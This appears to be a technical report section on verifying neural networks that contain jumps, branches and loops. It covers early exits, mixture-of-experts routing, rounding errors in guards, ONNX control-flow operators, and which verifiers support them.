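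Since h(x) = x − 1 + 2 · step(x), the lines for the step function give 3x − 1 ≤ h(x) ≤ 3x + 1 on [−1, 1]. At x = 0 these bounds allow every output from −1 to 1, so the verifier still needs a guard split to rule out an output of 0.

### Early exits

An early-exit network has extra classifiers, called exits, after some of its layers. It stops at the first exit whose confidence reaches a threshold and returns that exit's answer. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) explains that this saves computation on easy inputs, which don't need all the layers. The output can jump where an exit's confidence crosses the threshold, because the next exit may give a different answer.

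Verifying only the final layer of an early-exit network would miss some failures. In *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, Haque and Yang (2023) designed an attack that changes the answer at every early exit but not at the final layer. They tested these networks with attacks and proved nothing about whole input regions.

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, turned the robustness of these networks into a list of path cases. Let w be the correct class, p(j, c) the confidence of exit j in class c, and Tⱼ the threshold of exit j. The network keeps its answer throughout a region if no input in the region meets either of these descriptions:

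- **A wrong answer at an early exit.** For some exit e and some wrong class i, p(e, i) ≥ Tₑ, and p(j, w) ≤ Tⱼ at every exit j before e.
- **A wrong answer at the final layer.** Some wrong class scores at least as high as w, and p(j, w) ≤ Tⱼ at every early exit j.

The condition on earlier exits requires only that the correct class hasn't reached the threshold at any of them. If a wrong class reached it earlier, the input is a counterexample anyway. All thresholds are above 0.5, so two classes can't both reach the threshold at the same exit.

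Elboher and colleagues use strict inequalities for both confidence tests, which can miss an error when a confidence equals the threshold. If the network stops only above the threshold and the correct class has a confidence of exactly T, the network continues and may give a wrong answer later, but the strict test p(j, w) < Tⱼ excludes this input. Using ≥ and ≤, as above, covers ties under either stopping rule.

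The basic algorithm asks one question for each exit and each wrong class. With three early exits, a final layer and ten classes, this can mean 4 · 9 = 36 questions. The improved algorithm adds two checks at each early exit:

1. Is the confidence in the correct class always at least T? If so, every input that gets this far leaves with the correct answer, and later layers don't matter.
2. Is it always above 1 − T? If so, no wrong class can reach T, because the confidences sum to 1, and the verifier can skip the separate questions for this exit.

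For example, if T is 0.9 and the confidence in the correct class ranges from 0.7 to 0.95, the first check fails but the second succeeds. The verifier moves on to the next exit without checking each wrong class.

If all inputs in the region leave at the same exit, the improved algorithm doesn't need to analyze the layers after that exit. Its worst-case running time is then exponential in the number of neurons up to the exit, rather than in the whole network.

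Elboher and colleagues tested both algorithms with α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier and a limit of 30 minutes per example. The table shows the average time for a successful proof and the number of undecided problems.

| Network | Proof time, basic | Proof time, improved | Undecided, basic | Undecided, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 13.0 s | 1.1 s | 672 | 652 |
| CIFAR10, LeNet | 56.9 s | 7.3 s | 253 | 256 |
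| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 409 s | 42.6 s | 159 | 162 |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | no proofs | 1,532 s | 68 | 53 |

The extra checks made proofs much faster but settled few additional problems, except on VGG16. The underlying verifier couldn't handle these combined conditions, so the implementation checks each condition separately. This is sound for proofs, because if one condition is impossible, so is the combination. But it can lose precision, because two conditions may each be possible even when no single input satisfies both.

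Early exits can also make a network easier to verify. For a ResNet18 with early exits on CIFAR100, the improved algorithm proved robustness for 14 of 25 images when pixels could change by up to 0.001, taking about an hour per proof. Verification of the version without exits reached a two-hour limit on these images. But the two versions are different functions, so a proof for one doesn't carry over to the other.

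The position of the exit also matters. Moving the single exit of a ResNet18 from the second block to the first lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 87.6% but raised the number of proofs from 85 to 121 out of 420 problems. The number of counterexamples barely changed.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each input. With top-k routing, only the k highest-scoring experts run. The function h is a tiny example, with x + 1 and x − 1 as the experts and the sign of x as the router.

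Top-k routing makes sparse mixture-of-experts models discontinuous, as Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. Two arbitrarily close inputs can use different experts and produce very different outputs. Weighting the experts by their scores doesn't remove the jump, because the lowest-scoring of the k selected experts usually still has a positive weight when another expert replaces it.

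A path case for top-k routing fixes the set of chosen experts and requires each to score at least as high as every expert outside the set. If bounds on the scores show that only one set is possible in a region, the verifier can treat the model as an ordinary network there. Otherwise, the number of cases grows quickly. Choosing 2 of 8 experts gives 28 possible pairs, and if ten words or image patches each choose separately, one layer has 28¹⁰, or about 300 trillion, combinations.

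*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives certified robustness bounds for mixture-of-experts models, and for a weighted combination of a standard model and a more robust one. Any such bound that relies on Lipschitz constants needs routing without jumps. No complete verifier for top-k routing seems to have been published.

### Loops

A computation graph has no cycles, so a verifier has to unroll a loop into copies of its body. This is simple if the number of copies is known in advance. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of recurrent networks, whose loop runs once for each word of a text. A text of n words therefore needs n copies, and a proof for texts of 20 words doesn't cover texts of 21.

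Loops are harder to verify when the number of steps depends on the values. Consider a loop that halves x as long as x > 1. For x in [1, 10], it takes at most four halvings, since 10 becomes 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. We can therefore replace the loop with four copies of (x > 1 ? x/2 : x). Interval arithmetic with narrowing then bounds x after each copy by [0.5, 5], [0.5, 2.5], [0.5, 1.25] and [0.5, 1].

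The last interval also proves that x ≤ 1 after four copies, so the loop has always stopped by then. After only three copies, x can be as large as 1.25, so a proof with three copies would cover only inputs up to 8. Larger inputs need a fourth halving. To cover the whole box, a bounded proof has to include a check that no input is still in the loop after the last copy.

The output of this loop also jumps. It is 1 for x = 2 but just above 0.5 for x slightly above 2, because the loop runs once more.

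A loop invariant can cover any number of steps. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the halving loop and any starting value x ≥ 1, the condition x > 0.5 works:

1. It holds at the start because x ≥ 1.
2. A step only runs if x > 1, so x/2 > 0.5 afterward.
3. When the loop stops, x ≤ 1, so the output is between 0.5 and 1.

Proving that the loop stops requires a separate argument. Here, each step halves x, so x eventually falls to 1 or below.

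The same method applies to networks that repeat one layer until its values settle. An example is the step z ← 0.5z + x for x in [0, 1], starting from z = 0. If z lies in [0, 2], the next value lies in 0.5 · [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], so z always stays in this interval. The smaller interval [0, 1] doesn't work, because one step from it can reach 1.5.

A verifier therefore has to check whether the set after a step lies inside the set before it. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the usual sets for neural networks were designed for a small, fixed number of layers. None of them combines fast propagation, fast containment checks and good precision, so the paper introduces a new type of zonotope that does.

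### Smooth surrogates and sampled paths

To optimize a program by gradient descent, we need a gradient that accounts for the jump. One way to get one is to replace the program with a smooth surrogate. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) averages the output over random changes to the input. One of its methods runs both arms and weights each by the probability that the guard selects it. Near the decision boundary, these weights change with x, so the gradient depends on the height of the jump.

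If the random changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the surrogate for h is

x − 1 + 2Φ(x/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. At x = 0 the surrogate is −1 + 2 · 0.5 = 0, although h itself is never 0.

The opposite error would make a verifier unsound. For the step function on [−0.1, 0.1] with σ = 1, the surrogate stays between 0.46 and 0.54. A proof that the surrogate's output is between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore correct, but the same bound is false for the program, which returns only 0 or 1.

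To transfer a proof from the surrogate to the original program, we need a bound on the difference between their outputs. Near a jump of height H, this difference must reach at least H/2 because the surrogate is continuous. A smaller σ narrows the region with large errors but doesn't reduce the largest error. A verifier can use the surrogate away from the decision boundary and analyze both arms of the branch near it.

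Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger's goal is optimization, so they can accept further approximations. For example, the method that runs both arms treats every intermediate value as a mixture of normal distributions and merges some of these distributions to save time, so it produces an estimate rather than a bound.

Yang and Chaudhuri's method, differentiable symbolic execution, instead samples paths. In their example, y lies in [−2, 2] and the unsafe path requires y ≤ 1. This condition covers three quarters of the interval, so the unsafe path gets probability 0.75 and the safe path 0.25. Training minimizes the average safety loss over the paths, where the loss is 0 for a safe path and positive otherwise. One part of the gradient makes unsafe paths safer, and the other makes them less likely, for example by pushing y above 1.

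If the exact average is 0, every path is safe, so the program is safe up to the fixed number of steps that the method considers. But the method estimates the average from a sample, and Yang and Chaudhuri note that a low estimate doesn't guarantee safety. If an unsafe path has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples miss it about 99.9% of the time. To prove safety, a verifier has to check every possible path after training.

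### Rounding errors in guards

Rounding errors matter more for functions with jumps. If the input of a ReLU is off by 10⁻¹⁶, its output is off by at most 10⁻¹⁶. The same error in the input of h can make the program take the other branch, which changes the output by about 2.

For example, let x = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3. In exact arithmetic, x is 0, so h(x) = −1. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so x is about 5.6 · 10⁻¹⁷ and h(x) = 1. In single precision, 0.1 + 0.2 rounds to the same number as 0.3, so x is 0 and h(x) = −1 again.

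*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the outputs that the computer actually produces. Those outputs can vary with the hardware and software, which determine the order of additions and therefore affect rounding.

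They built networks that exploit this. One contains a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In single precision, the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition and the result is 0, whereas double precision gives 1. This difference switches on a hidden part of the network that changes its answers. The network's accuracy on MNIST was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

A second network's output depends on the order in which numbers are added. On the same graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% when it classified one image at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten at once.

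Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN and DeepPoly, and all ten missed the hidden behavior that depends on precision. They also all missed the hidden behavior in the network with the hardest test for the order of additions, although none of the study's eight computing environments triggered it.

These ReLU networks are continuous, so they need huge weights to turn a rounding error into a different answer. With a conditional branch, ordinary numbers such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are enough. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is about the same problem for Lipschitz certificates.

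The standard defense against rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, present JET, a solver that does this on graphics processors. They found that several leading verifiers give wrong results because of rounding. They also warn that a verifier that computes its bounds carefully can still become unsound when it passes a problem to a mixed-integer solver.

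This kind of rounding keeps a proof about exact arithmetic sound, but the proof may not hold for the deployed program. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed in one order can exclude an output that another order produces. If the deployed program always uses the same known order and precision, interval arithmetic that follows them exactly is practically sound.

For a guard g(x) > c, suppose the deployed program's value for g(x) is off by at most e. The first arm can run whenever g(x) ≥ c − e, and the second whenever g(x) ≤ c + e, so a verifier has to check both arms when g(x) is within e of c. For h with e = 10⁻⁷, the first arm can run for x as low as −10⁻⁷, so its output is at least 0.9999999. The second arm's output is at most −0.9999999. If rounding in the arms themselves is also small, h still can't be 0. But h(x) may no longer be negative for every x ≤ 0, as it is in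 exact arithmetic.

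## Which published verifiers accept control flow

A verifier can analyze a conditional branch only if the branch is in the graph it receives. An exporter has to write the branch into a file, and the verifier has to be able to read it. Tools differ widely in what they accept, and it helps to separate four levels of support:

- **Fixed piecewise operations**, such as ReLU, max and clipping. The tool's developers can work out the bounds for each operation once.
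- **Elementwise selection**, usually called "where". The program computes both arms, then picks a result from one of them for each element.
- **True conditionals.** The program runs only one arm.
- **Data-dependent loops.** The number of steps depends on the input.

Nearly every verifier supports fixed piecewise operations. Support for the other levels is rarer, and the documentation often leaves it unclear.

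### Where, If and Loop in ONNX

Many verifiers read networks from files in ONNX, an exchange format that stores a network as a computation graph. ONNX has operators for selection, conditionals and loops.

ONNX's *Where* takes a condition and two tensors (arrays of numbers), X and Y. It returns the element of X wherever the condition is true and the element of Y elsewhere. For the condition (true, false), X = (1, 2) and Y = (10, 20), the result is (1, 20). Both tensors are inputs to the operator, so the graph computes both in full before *Where* selects from them.

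Bounding each arm over the whole input interval can make the joined bound useless. Take (x > 1 ? 1/x : 0) for x in [0, 2]. The output never exceeds 1, but 1/x has no upper bound on the whole interval, so the join of the two arms is [0, ∞). We can fix this by replacing 1/x with 1/max(x, 1), which has the same value whenever x > 1. The first arm then lies in [0.5, 1], and the join is [0, 1].

Unused arms can also turn derivatives into NaN ("not a number"). In a PyTorch forum thread, *Torch.where() not working and returns nan value when using exp() function*, a user wrote an activation function that returns x for x > 30 and uses a formula with exp(x) for smaller values. For very large x, exp(x) overflows to infinity. The selection discards that result, but the backward pass still multiplies the unused arm's gradient, 0, by infinity, which gives NaN. The user fixed this by feeding 0 into the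 exponential wherever x > 30.

ONNX's *If* stores each branch as a separate graph and runs one of them based on a single true-or-false value, so it can't choose different branches for different images in a batch. The branches must return the same number of outputs with the same data types, but the shapes may differ. For example, one branch can return a vector of two numbers and the other a vector of three. When the shapes differ, the results have no interval join, so a verifier has to keep the cases separate or reject the graph.

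If both branches return the same shape and finish without errors, replacing If with Where gives the same output but takes more computation. Hugging Face's *ai.onnx.If* describes such a replacement for software that can't run the stored graphs, and warns against treating it as ONNX's If. The replacement selects between two tensors of equal size that have already been computed.

ONNX's *Loop* runs a stored graph repeatedly. It can stop after a maximum number of steps, when a condition becomes false, or at whichever comes first. In the documentation's example, b starts at 6 and the maximum is 10 steps. Each step records 2b, replaces b with 3 − b, and continues only if 3 + b > 3 − b for the old b:

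1. b = 6. The loop records 12, sets b to −3 and continues, because 9 > −3.
2. b = −3. The loop records −6, sets b to 6 and stops, because 0 is less than 6.

If b started at −1, the loop would stop after one step and record one number instead of two, so both the shape and the values of the output depend on the data.

If the file gives the maximum number of steps as a constant, a verifier can unroll the loop into that many copies of its body, with a guard on each copy if there is also a stopping condition. If the program computes the maximum at run time or has no maximum, the verifier needs a proved limit on the number of steps or a loop invariant.

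### How tracing can drop an arm

ONNX's If only helps if the exporter writes it to the file. Many exporters trace a single run of the program, and George and colleagues warn that the resulting graph may contain only the operations of that run. Here is the function h from the discussion of jumps, written in Python:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x > 0:
        return x + 1
    else:
        return x - 1
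```

Suppose we trace this program at x = −0.5. Python evaluates the test, and the exporter records only the subtraction of 1. For x in [−1, 1], the output of the exported graph lies in [−2, 0], so a verifier can prove that the output is never positive. The proof is correct for the exported graph, but the program returns 1.5 at x = 0.5.

Even a better verifier can't detect this error, because the exported file doesn't contain the other branch. Comparing the exported graph with the program on test inputs reveals the error only if at least one input is positive.

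A safe rewrite uses selection:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    return torch.where(x > 0, x + 1, x - 1)
```

The trace now contains the comparison, both arms and the selection, regardless of the example input. This removes the false proof, but a verifier that joins the arms still can't prove that h is never 0.

If the verifier doesn't accept Where, we can do a guard split by hand. We export the arms as separate graphs and check x + 1 on [0, 1] and x − 1 on [−1, 0], so the verifier only handles addition and subtraction. We must check ourselves that the two cases cover every input and that each arm is matched to the right case.

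Tracing has the same effect on loops. The loop that halves x while x > 1 runs twice from x = 3, so a trace at x = 3 contains two halvings. For x = 10, the traced graph returns 2.5, while the program returns 0.625.

A simple check is to list the operators in the exported file. If the program branches on its input but the file contains no comparison, Where or If operator, the exporter has probably dropped a branch.

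### α,β-CROWN and auto_LiRPA

The tutorial by Li and colleagues lists "some" of the operators that α,β-CROWN supports. The list includes arithmetic, ReLU, hardtanh (which clips its input), absolute value, max, min and softmax, but not `where`, `if` or `loop`. The status of these three is "not documented", because the list is partial and the verifier may still accept them.

The list also contains gather, which looks up entries of a tensor by their position. If the position depends on the input, a lookup acts like a conditional branch with one arm per entry, and its output can change discontinuously. The tutorial doesn't specify whether the position may depend on the input.

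The auto_LiRPA library derives the bounds from the computation graph of a model's PyTorch code, so users only need to write the ordinary forward computation. Anyone who writes a Python "if" in that code should check that the graph contains both branches.

Users can add missing operators. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, they wrap the operation in a PyTorch function that ONNX can represent, call it from the model, write a class that computes its bounds, and register the class under the operator's name. For example, a class for the step function could return the two lines that bound a step. This operator alone is enough to express h.

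The soundness of the proof then depends on the user's class. The theorem that Li and colleagues state for bound propagation assumes a valid linear relaxation for every operation, so it does not guarantee sound bounds if the relaxation of a new operation is wrong. Bounding the Jacobian of such a model would add another risk, because setting the step function's derivative to 0 ignores the jump.

A claim that a verifier "supports Where" can mean two things. If the condition is a fixed mask, as in many language models, the input can't change it, so the guard is decided and the verifier uses the bounds of the selected elements. If the condition depends on the input, the verifier needs a rule for undecided guards. A tool could accept the first kind of Where and reject the second.

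### TorchLean

TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues in the proof assistant Lean, explicitly excludes data-dependent branching and loops from its verifier graph. The user instead fixes the structure at compile time, for example by unrolling a recurrent network for texts of a fixed length.

TorchLean programs can still use ordinary if-statements and loops in "eager" mode, which executes each operation immediately and records it. Two theorems show why this isn't enough for verification:

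- **For one eager run**, there is a graph with the same values and gradients as that run.
- **For a program in a restricted language**, the compiled graph gives the same result as the program on every input.

The first theorem gives the graph x − 1 if we run h at −0.5 and x + 1 if we run it at 0.5. Each graph is correct for its run, but neither describes h on all of [−1, 1]. A proof about a region needs the second theorem, which covers simple forward computations without data-dependent branching. George and colleagues leave a version for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

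Lookups are similarly limited. TorchLean can select a row of a table by multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, but its verified graph does not include general lookups or slices whose size depends on the data.

Within these limits, TorchLean reduces how much of a verifier we have to trust. An external solver can propose bounds, and a small checker in Lean then confirms them against the graph. A bug in the solver can cause a proof to fail, but it can't make the checker accept a false bound.

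TorchLean still needs good bounds to prove robustness. On 30 robustness problems for MNIST networks, its interval arithmetic proved none and its linear bounds proved 6. An external α-CROWN solver found sufficient bounds for 13, but these count as proved only after Lean has checked them. The check in this experiment used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and its agreement with exact arithmetic is assumed rather than proved.

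### Vehicle and branches around the network

In many systems the control flow is in the surrounding software, which may call the network only in certain situations. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for stating what a network has to guarantee inside such a system. Its specifications can contain "if", and a compiler translates them into queries for Marabou.

To see how an "if" can disappear in such a translation, suppose we want to prove "if A then P, otherwise Q" for every input. A counterexample is an input that meets one of two descriptions:

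- A is true and P is false.
- A is false and Q is false.

Each description can become a separate query. If neither query has a solution, the property holds.

Vehicle doesn't extend what Marabou can prove. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and can only search for an input that satisfies them. A specification can therefore use the guard 2x > 2, but x² > 2 produces an error. Mixing "for every" and "there exists" in a way that Marabou can't express also produces an error.

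Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a simulated car that has to stay on a road 6 units wide in a changing crosswind. A network adjusts the car's sideways speed based on the current sensor reading x and the previous one, y. The safety proof requires that

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

This can fail if the expression is too large or too small, so the compiler produces two queries. It also converts the units. The network receives (x + 4)/8 instead of x, so the range [−3.25, 3.25] becomes [0.09375, 0.90625].

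Marabou checks this one-step property. A proof in Agda, another proof assistant, then shows by induction that the car never leaves the road, however many steps it drives. The proof assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is off by at most 0.25. Marabou therefore never has to unroll the car's control loop, which has no fixed length.

Daggitt and colleagues also proved in Agda that the translation into Marabou queries is sound, assuming that networks compute with real numbers. They haven't verified the translation into Agda, and Agda accepts, without checking, Vehicle's report that the network has the required property. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file to guard against accidental changes, so Agda proofs that rely on the report fail if someone retrains the network.

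### Comparison of tools

In the first table, "unsupported" means that a paper excludes the operation or covers only functions without it. "Not documented" means that the publications discussed here neither list the operation nor rule it out, so the code may accept it.

| Tool | Fixed piecewise operations | Selection (where) | Conditional (if) | Data-dependent loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN with auto_LiRPA | ReLU, clipping, absolute value, max, min | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
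| Marabou | ReLU, and sign in an extended version | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| NNV | ReLU | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| AI2 | ReLU, max-pooling | As a case list | As a case list with affine arms | Unsupported |
| DeepJ | ReLU, max, min | As one conditional per element | Supported | Unsupported |
| *RecurJac* and LipMIP | ReLU, and leaky ReLU in *RecurJac* | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
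| TorchLean | ReLU, absolute value, max, min | Not documented | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Vehicle | Those of Marabou | Not documented | In the specification, outside the network | In a separate Agda proof |

NNV computes the set of states that a system containing a neural network can reach. Daggitt and colleagues list it among the tools for networks that control physical systems. Models of such systems sometimes switch between equations when a condition holds, but a tool that handles this switching doesn't necessarily accept an If node inside the network.

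Accepting an operator is only part of the question, since a tool may bound its values correctly and its derivatives incorrectly:

| Tool | What it bounds | Jumps allowed | What the soundness claim assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN with auto_LiRPA | Values and Jacobians | For values, if the operation has a valid relaxation | A valid linear relaxation for every operation, exact arithmetic |
| Marabou | Values | At the sign function | A small enough gap at the sign function, exact arithmetic |
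| NNV | Values | Not documented | Not documented |
| AI2 | Values | Yes | Each step keeps every possible output |
| DeepJ | Values and Clarke Jacobians | For values only | For derivatives, the arms agree at the decision boundary |
| *RecurJac* and LipMIP | Derivatives | No | Lipschitz activation functions |
| TorchLean | Values, and derivatives of some smooth operations | Not documented | The graph matches the intended program, and each operation has a sound rule |
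| Vehicle | Values, through Marabou | Between cases of the specification | Marabou's answers are correct, real arithmetic |

### VNN-LIB 2.0

A verifier also needs a precise statement of the property, which many tools read from a file in VNN-LIB, a standard query language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal syntax and semantics. A query declares one or more networks and lists assertions about their inputs and outputs. The verifier then checks whether any input satisfies all the assertions. To prove a property, we assert its negation and show that no input satisfies it.

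VNN-LIB leaves the meaning of operators such as ReLU, Where and If to what Roy and colleagues call a network theory. This theory specifies the available number types and the mathematical function each model computes. In practice, each version of ONNX's operator set has its own network theory, and the verifier reads the version from the model file. A change to an ONNX operator therefore doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB.

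ONNX has no formal semantics yet, so the precise meaning of a query about a network with an If node depends on ONNX's informal documentation. A working group began developing a formal semantics for a subset of ONNX in 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

Number types matter too, because rounding can change which branch runs. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a verifier ignore rounding if the query declares the type "real", on the understanding that the result may not hold for the deployed network.

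Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. Version 2.0 allows several networks in a query, which makes it possible to state a property of a conditional branch without an If node. Suppose we want to prove F(x) > 0 for

F(x) = (g(x) > c ? f₁(x) : f₂(x)).

We export g, f₁ and f₂ as three networks, assert that they receive the same input x from the box, and ask whether any x satisfies

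(g(x) > c and f₁(x) ≤ 0) or (g(x) ≤ c and f₂(x) ≤ 0).

If none does, the property holds, even if F jumps at the decision boundary. The verifier must support queries with several networks, and it may need the constraint on g to bound the arms tightly. The deployed program must also combine the three networks in exactly this way.

### What VNN-COMP tests

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, pairs each ONNX network with a VNN-LIB property. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and came first in every scored benchmark, according to Verified Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA*. This is strong evidence that α,β-CROWN is fast and precise on the networks in those benchmarks, but it doesn't show how the verifier handles operators that the benchmarks don't contain.

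Recent benchmarks include image classifiers, vision transformers, neural controllers, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and networks inside computer systems. Their descriptions usually focus on the architecture and the property, so they don't show whether a file contains a Where, If or Loop operator. This report therefore does not establish whether any recent benchmark tests a conditional with an undecided guard.

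The collision avoidance benchmark leaves out the control flow of the system it is based on. The original system has 45 networks, and ordinary code chooses one based on the previous advice to the pilot and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each competition problem concerns only one of these networks, so even proofs for all 45 would not cover a mistake in the code that chooses between them.

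We can find out whether a benchmark tests control flow by listing the operators in its ONNX files, including those in the graphs stored inside If and Loop nodes. For each Where or If, we also have to check whether its condition depends on the input and whether the property's input region allows both outcomes. If either answer is no, a verifier can solve the problem without a rule for conditions that could go either way.
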